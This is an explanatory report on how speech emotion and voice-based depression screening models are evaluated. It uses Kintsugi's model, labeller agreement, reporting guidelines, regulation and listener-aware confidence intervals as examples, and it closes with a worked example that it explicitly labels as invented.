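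Kintsugi's machine learning team described that later model in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*. They had 64,828 recordings, totalling 863 hours, of people talking about subjects such as a favourite holiday or sport. With sensitivity and specificity set equal, the model reached 71.1% on both for depression and 70.7% for anxiety, averaged over several cutoffs on the questionnaire. If 10% of people scored above the cutoff and the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 71%, about 21% of the people it flagged would have scored above the cutoff.

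Two details of the data are unclear. The team writes that no speaker appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, but the three sets add up to 35,143 people, 686 more than the stated total. Either a figure is wrong or some people are in more than one set. The paper also describes the questionnaires as self-administered, but Kintsugi's *dam-dataset*, the description published with the data, says that clinicians administered some of them.

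#### Training with unreliable scores

The team expected the questionnaire scores to contain errors. Their first model improved for a few rounds of training and then began to overfit, which means that it learned peculiarities of the training recordings that didn't help with new ones. To reduce this, they gave the model two clips of each person and added a penalty for scoring them differently:

penalty = (score for clip 1 − score for clip 2)² ÷ 4

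The penalty is 0.09 if the two clips get scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and zero if both get 0.5. The model could avoid this penalty by giving everyone the same score, so the team combined it with the usual penalty for failing to predict the questionnaire result.

With the new penalty, the result for depression rose from 67.5% to 69.7%. A model often memorises a wrong label by using an incidental detail of one clip, such as a cough or an unusual word, which is harder when the score also has to fit another clip. The team changed how it selected the clips at the same time, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

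The method makes the model less sensitive to unreliable labels but does not correct them. If a depressed woman denied all her symptoms on the questionnaire, both of her clips have the same wrong score, and the penalty pushes the model to treat them alike. The penalty also favors using anything that stays the same between clips recorded minutes apart, including the microphone and the speaker's ordinary voice.

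The team then trained part of the model, which took only audio as input, to reproduce a transcript-based model's internal representation of what the person had said. This brought the result to 71.1%, but made it harder to claim that the software relies only on how people speak. The team tested this by cloning the voices from 590 recordings and having all the clones read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The result fell from 70.3% on the original recordings to 61.9%, and a passage from *1984* gave 61.8%. The model could therefore detect something in the voice alone, but much of its advantage over guessing disappeared when everyone said the same words. Some of the drop may be due to the artificial voices.

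#### One score or two?

The model produces separate scores for depression and anxiety. People's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.846, which is unsurprising because many people have both conditions. But the model's two scores correlated at 0.999, and the team calls the reason an open question.

One possible explanation is that the voice gives the model information only about distress in general. Suppose a teacher predicts pupils' marks in history and geography only from the hours they study. The two predictions will always rise and fall together, even though the real marks do not. A model with weak evidence about two related conditions can behave the same way. The design of the network may contribute, since both scores come from the same features. Random errors in the questionnaires would also lower the correlation between people's answers, but not between the predictions.

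Whatever the cause, the second score adds almost nothing to the first, so the model can't identify someone who is anxious but not depressed. At a public meeting of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2025, a committee member asked how objective measures could distinguish conditions with similar symptoms. Grace Chang, Kintsugi's founder and chief executive, replied that vocal measurements capture physiological differences between them, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The near-perfect correlation between the two scores in the model that the company later released is hard to reconcile with that answer.

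#### The trial against clinicians

Kintsugi also planned to test its software against diagnoses. In an early pilot, it compared the software's output with the result of a psychiatrist's SCID interview, and ran the software on audio from that same interview. This made shared errors likely, because a patient who played down her symptoms could skew both results. It also made the software's task easier, because the patient was talking about her symptoms. Judging mood from a conversation about sport, for example, would be harder.

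For the main trial, Kintsugi planned to enrol up to 1,000 English-speaking adults in the United States and compare the software's results with diagnoses from the SCID-5, the version of the interview based on DSM-5. This would have been a much better test than another comparison with the PHQ-9. The paper on the released model reports results only against questionnaires.

At the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), Chang argued that even the SCID-5 is unreliable, with a kappa of 0.28, and that a perfect model scored against it would therefore reach only 75% sensitivity and specificity.

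The figure of 0.28 appears to come from the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians did not use the SCID. The 75% is roughly right under one set of assumptions. Suppose half the patients are depressed and two clinicians are equally accurate, with unrelated mistakes. Then

kappa = (2 × accuracy − 1)²

A kappa of 0.28 implies that each clinician is right about 76% of the time, so a perfect model would match one of them on that share of patients. Lobbestael and colleagues found a kappa of 0.66 for an earlier version of the SCID, which would raise the match to about 91%. That figure may be too high, because their raters judged the same interviews.

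The limit also changes with prevalence. If only 10% of patients were depressed, a kappa of 0.28 would imply that clinicians were right 86% of the time. Measured against their diagnoses, a perfect model would have a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 98%. Unreliable diagnoses can hide a model's accuracy, as Chang argued, but 75% is not a general limit.

#### Did Kintsugi apply to the FDA?

Kintsugi wanted permission to market its software through the FDA's De Novo process, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. Accounts differ on whether it ever applied. The company's slides for the November 2025 meeting, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, mention a trial "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests it had already applied. But the same slides list only four preliminary meetings with the FDA, one a year from 2022 to 2025, and the FDA calls the submission "upcoming"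 in its summary.

Later accounts also suggest that Kintsugi never filed with the FDA. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. Innolitics, a consultancy that advises companies on FDA applications, states outright in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi never got to file, and that it spent $16 million on regulatory work. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, which announced the closure in early 2026, Chang wrote that the company had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance". The FDA had not cleared the software, though a reader could easily take this statement to mean that it had.

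Kintsugi released its model publicly, along with the model's scores and the questionnaire results for the validation and test recordings. Other researchers can now examine its errors against the PHQ-9, but they would need to record and interview new people to find out how well it detects depression.

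## What should an evaluation report about label uncertainty?

To judge a model's score, readers need to know how people made the labels behind it, and researchers often leave this out. In a 2019 audit, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, examined 164 papers, mostly on classifying Twitter posts by machine learning. In 74 of them, the researchers had collected new labels from people. The table shows how many of the 74 papers included some basic facts:

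| Information about the labels | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who the labellers were | 56 | 76% |
| How many labellers there were | 41 | 55% |
| Whether several people labelled the same items | 40 | 54% |
| Definitions or examples that labellers received | 32 | 43% |
| A measure of agreement | 27 | 36% |
| Training with feedback | 11 | 15% |
| A link to the labelled data | 8 | 11% |

When a report omits a fact about its labelling, readers can't tell whether the labelling was careless or just not fully described. For example, a team may have trained its labellers and not mentioned it.

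Geiger and colleagues also reported how often their labellers agreed. In the first round, five students read each paper, and all five gave the same answer to 67% of the questions on average. In the second round, at least two people rechecked each paper, and the figure rose to 85%. The team had clarified its instructions between rounds, but two people also agree more easily than five. If every labeller had given the usual answer 92% of the time in both rounds, all five would have agreed 66% of the time and any two would have agreed 85% of the time. The whole improvement could therefore come from having fewer labellers.

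More recent work on language data found similar gaps. James cites a 2024 analysis in which Klie and colleagues found inconsistent quality control across 591 datasets. Many teams had reported agreement without accounting for unbalanced categories, sample size or the labellers' expertise.

*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers explained their models' decisions in 30 clinical speech studies, so it is only indirect evidence about labels. It warns that the studies may have a high risk of bias and that researchers keep using the same benchmark datasets. When many teams share a dataset, its labelling mistakes affect all their results.

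### What the reporting guidelines cover

Several medical guidelines deal with part of the problem. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers should report about a model that predicts a health outcome, such as a diagnosis of depression. Researchers should define the outcome and explain how and when they assessed it. If the assessment required subjective judgement, they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. They should also report any steps to keep the assessors from seeing information that could sway them, give reasons for omitting any data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. None of the statement's 27 items covers how far the assessors agreed.

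TRIPOD+AI is also poorly suited to programs that infer illness from an estimate of emotion. When a program estimates sadness from speech and then infers depression, the outcome is depression and the sadness score is a predictor. Researchers have to describe the people who assess a predictor only if measuring it requires subjective judgement. A computer calculates the sadness score, so a team could reasonably skip this item, even though the program was trained on listeners' judgements of sadness.

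*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of such studies. Readers use it to check whether researchers assessed the outcome appropriately, in a similar way for everyone, at a suitable time and without using the predictors. A reader could mark down a study for using an unreliable diagnosis, but none of the tool's 34 questions mentions agreement between raters. The check on predictors would catch the problem in Kintsugi's early pilot, where the psychiatrist's diagnosis and the software's result came from the same interview.

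The newest checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies is STARD-AI, published in September 2025 and listed in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). It builds on STARD 2015, under which researchers describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and explain why they chose it. They also state how they handled inconclusive cases and whether the people applying the standard knew the test's results.

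The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), based on guidelines that Kottner, Audigé and colleagues published in 2011, focuses on agreement. Researchers who use it describe the raters' training and experience, state whether the raters worked independently, and report reliability and agreement with a measure of uncertainty. But the checklist is for studies that set out to measure reliability, so a team testing a model on an existing corpus may not think of using it.

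The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* lists GRRAS-COSMIN, a replacement for the 2011 GRRAS guidelines. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* argues that methods have advanced enough since then to require an update.

A team could follow TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI and GRRAS without reporting how it broke ties, how its model performed on clips that listeners disagreed about, or what score a perfect model could reach. Future audits may miss these omissions too. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system for comparing how completely researchers report their studies, but it covers only what TRIPOD+AI includes.

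### FDA guidance and the EU AI Act

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that companies describe how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians' judgements set the standard, the guidance also recommends reporting how much those judgements vary, both between clinicians and when the same clinician repeats an assessment. FDA guidance is not binding, and these recommendations concern the reference standard, so a company could follow them and still reveal little about the crowd workers who labelled its emotion data.

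Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, at work and in education. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission interprets narrowly. Under its 2025 guidelines, for example, software for detecting depression or burnout at work remains banned. A clinic that screens its patients is outside the ban because it is neither their employer nor their school.

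Emotion recognition that the Act permits generally counts as high-risk, as do many AI medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must document how they labelled the data and what they assume the data measure, and must declare the system's accuracy. The Act does not set a minimum level of agreement between labellers or prescribe how to report it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for emotion recognition and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

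### A reporting list

An evaluation of a speech emotion model or a voice screener should report the following, as far as each item applies:

1. What the label measures. It may be intended, perceived or felt emotion, a questionnaire score or a diagnosis. Giordano and colleagues recommend describing a score against actors' instructions as recovery of the requested emotion, because it does not show that the model hears what listeners hear.

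2. Who labelled the recordings, and under what conditions. This includes the listeners' language, training and instructions, whether they saw the speaker, and the order in which they heard the clips. A reader who sees the instructions may be able to spot a misunderstanding that all the labellers shared.

3. The number of votes per clip and the number of clips per listener. The same total could come from hundreds of people or mainly from two, whose habits would then shape most of the labels.

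4. How votes became labels, including the rule for ties. Giordano and colleagues' tie rule settled the label for 145 of their 1,380 test clips, and another rule would have changed the models' scores without any change in the models.

5. Which clips the team left out, and why, with separate counts for training and testing. Leaving out disputed clips usually raises the score.

6. Agreement among listeners, with the name of the coefficient and a confidence interval. The team should calculate it on the test clips before removing any, because agreement in the rest of a corpus may be much higher or lower.

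7. Results at each level of agreement. An error on a clip that every listener called sad is stronger evidence of a fault in the model than an error on a clip that split them three to two.

8. A score against the vote distribution, if the model gives probabilities. Accuracy ignores how confident the model is. The team should also give the score that a perfect model would get with the same number of votes per clip.

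9. An estimated performance ceiling, as a range and with its scoring rule. A single figure would look too certain.

10. The reference standard's own error. For a questionnaire, this means its accuracy against interviews in similar people. For an interview, it means how often a second interviewer reaches the same diagnosis. The team should also give the time between the recording and the assessment, since a patient's condition can change.

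11. Results by patient group, with the number of people in each. An average can hide frequent false alarms among people whose illness alters their voice, and the counts show whether a group is large enough to judge.

In its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity" when the comparison is not with an accepted reference standard. A developer who has only questionnaire scores could report that a test flagged 73% of people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, which is more accurate than saying it detected 73% of people with depression.

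### An interval for both clips and listeners

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change with another sample, but many intervals account only for a different sample of clips. If the same listeners label all the clips, adding clips does not show how the result would change with other listeners.

Suppose ten listeners each label the same 500 clips, and a model's answers match 60% of their votes. The uncertainty has three parts:

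variance of the score = clip variance ÷ number of clips + listener variance ÷ number of listeners + remaining variance ÷ number of votes

Clip variance reflects how much easier some clips are to match than others, and listener variance reflects how much easier some listeners are to match. The remaining variance comes from individual votes that neither explains. If the three variances are 0.08, 0.01 and 0.15, the variance of the score is

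0.08 ÷ 500 + 0.01 ÷ 10 + 0.15 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00119

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.034, so the 95% interval runs from 53% to 67%, about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. An interval that treats the ten listeners as fixed would run from 57% to 63%. It would be correct for a claim about these ten people but far too narrow for a claim about listeners in general.

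Listeners are the main source of uncertainty in this example, so adding clips helps very little:

| Clips | Listeners | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 60% ± 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 60% ± 6.5 points |
| 500 | 20 | 60% ± 5.1 points |

The formula works when every listener labels every clip. In most speech corpora, each person labels only some of them, and researchers can use a bootstrap instead. This method imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the data:

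1. Draw speakers at random until there are as many as in the test set. After each draw, return the speaker to the pool, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Use all the clips from each speaker drawn.
2. Draw listeners in the same way.
3. Keep only the votes that the chosen listeners gave to the chosen clips. If the draw includes a listener three times, count that listener's votes three times.
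4. Recalculate the labels, the agreement and the model's score.
5. Repeat the process about 2,000 times and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

Drawing speakers rather than clips matters because clips from one person tend to be similar. If a model misclassifies one clip from a quiet speaker, it may misclassify all twenty of her clips.

When a bootstrap draw includes the same listener more than once, the copies always agree, so researchers should skip those pairs when they calculate agreement. Otherwise the coefficient will be too high. Each draw also omits about 37% of the listeners, which makes the plurality labels less stable than the originals and can lower the model's average score. Centring the interval on the original score is therefore safer than taking the middle 95% of the bootstrap results.

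Giordano and colleagues resampled only the clips. Their best model trained on actors' instructions, tested against those instructions, scored 0.079 higher than their best model trained on plurality labels, tested against plurality labels, with an interval of 0.058 to 0.099. They state that the interval excludes uncertainty from training the models and choosing the best ones. Also resampling listeners would probably have changed the interval little, since 829 people labelled the corpus, but it could matter a great deal in a study with three speech therapists. Three people are also too few to estimate reliably how much therapists vary, so researchers running such a study should limit their claim to those three.

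### An invented example

Suppose a company claims that its voice screener "recognises emotion with 81% accuracy and detects depression with 73% sensitivity and 83% specificity". The example and all the figures below are invented.

The first part of a fuller report would describe the emotion labels:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| What the labels measure | Whether listeners heard callers as sad, neutral, happy or angry |
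| Recordings | 2,000 clips from phone calls by 200 people |
| Listeners | 60 native speakers, who heard the sound only, in random order |
| Votes | Five per clip; about 167 per listener |
| Rule for labels | The category with the most votes; no label for ties |
| Clips left out of the 81% figure | 1,100, because fewer than four listeners agreed |
| Agreement on all clips | Fleiss's kappa of 0.29 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.35) |
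| Accuracy on all 1,700 clips with a label | 68% (63% to 73%) |
| Brier score on all clips | 0.24; about 0.10 for a perfect model |
| Share of individual votes matched | 54%; 40% for always answering "neutral" |
| Ceiling for matching individual votes | Between 54% and 68% |

The company's 81% is correct for the 900 clips on which at least four listeners agreed. The results at each level of agreement explain the fall to 68%:

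| Votes for the leading category | Clips | Model matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 400 | 88% |
| Four | 500 | 76% |
| Three | 600 | 58% |
| Two, without a tie | 200 | 40% |
| Tie | 300 | No label |

The ceiling can't be much below 54%, since the model already agrees with that share of the listeners' votes. The upper estimate of the ceiling is the average share of votes for the most popular category, which tends to be too high with only five listeners. The model may therefore be close to the best possible score or up to 14 points below it.

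The second part concerns depression. The company tested its screener on 1,000 patients in general practice, who completed the PHQ-9 and had a diagnostic interview within a week of the recording. Its published figures used only the questionnaire:

| | Judged by PHQ-9 | Judged by interview |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 220 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged by the screener | 160 (73%) | 65 (65%) |
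| People without depression | 780 | 900 |
| Of these, cleared by the screener | 650 (83%) | 675 (75%) |
| Share of the 290 flagged people who have depression | 55% | 22% |

The screener appears more accurate when judged against the questionnaire than against the interview because the screener and the questionnaire misclassify many of the same people. Of the 135 people who scored 10 or more on the questionnaire but were not depressed according to the interview, the screener flagged 100.

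The interview is also imperfect, so the report would add that a second clinician separately interviewed 100 of the patients, and that the two sets of diagnoses had a kappa of 0.70. With the interview as the reference, the 95% intervals are 55% to 74% for sensitivity, 72% to 78% for specificity and 18% to 28% for the share of flagged people who have depression. These intervals account for uncertainty from sampling patients but not for errors in the interviews.

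Sixty of the patients had Parkinson's disease. The screener cleared 30 of the 54 who were not depressed, a specificity of 56% (42% to 68%). It flagged four of the six who were depressed, but with so few people the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

An accurate summary would now be: "The screener matched listeners' most common answer on 68% of clips that had one. It flagged 290 of 1,000 general-practice patients. Interviews found depression in 65 of those 290 and in 35 patients the screener had not flagged. False alarms were more common among patients with Parkinson's." A clinic reading this would know to expect more than three false alarms for every correct flag.

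### Cost, privacy and length

Most items on the list require no new data, because a team already knows who its listeners were, how it broke ties and which clips it dropped. Collecting extra votes takes fairly little work if a team does it only for the test set. At half a minute per vote, ten more votes on each of 500 clips would take about 42 hours of listening.

Diagnostic interviews cost much more. A team could interview everyone the screener flags and a random tenth of the people it clears, then count each cleared person they interview as ten. In the invented study, this would take 361 interviews instead of 1,000, but the team would expect to find only three or four of the 35 missed cases. If it happened to find two, the estimated sensitivity would be 76%, and if it found six, 52%. This approach is reasonable for estimating how many positive results are correct, but it leaves sensitivity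 very uncertain. If the team interviewed only the flagged people, it couldn't estimate sensitivity at all, because it would never find a missed case.

Privacy is a more serious objection to publishing individual votes. Researchers need to know which votes came from the same listener, but a random code can replace each listener's name. Using new codes in every dataset makes it harder to follow someone from one project to another. Codes offer little protection in a team of three experts, whose colleagues may recognise them from their qualifications or the number of clips they labelled. Such a team could keep the votes private and publish the interval, the program that calculated it and the amount of variation between listeners. It could still describe its listeners as a group, which is enough for most purposes.

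Protecting privacy can also limit what other researchers can check. Giordano and colleagues recommend storing the vote counts, the rule for combining votes and the original instruction separately, so that others can recalculate the labels under a different rule. Vote counts alone allow this without identifying anyone, but they don't allow other researchers to resample listeners. A team that withholds the listener codes should therefore run the resampling analysis before publishing.

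Important results can be hard to find in a long report. Collins and colleagues allow researchers to put details in supplementary files, and the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* encourages them to provide detailed results online. The main text of a screening study needs only the share of clips left out, the accuracy on the other listed categories of clips, the agreement among listeners, and the number of flagged people who were ill according to the best available standard. The abstract should report the result for all patients rather than the highest score in the paper.

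A team can also complete every item and still have done a poor study. Collins and colleagues warn that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality, and neither is the list above. If listeners barely agree, reporting their kappa does not make the labels more reliable, but it can help a clinic see that it should not depend on them.
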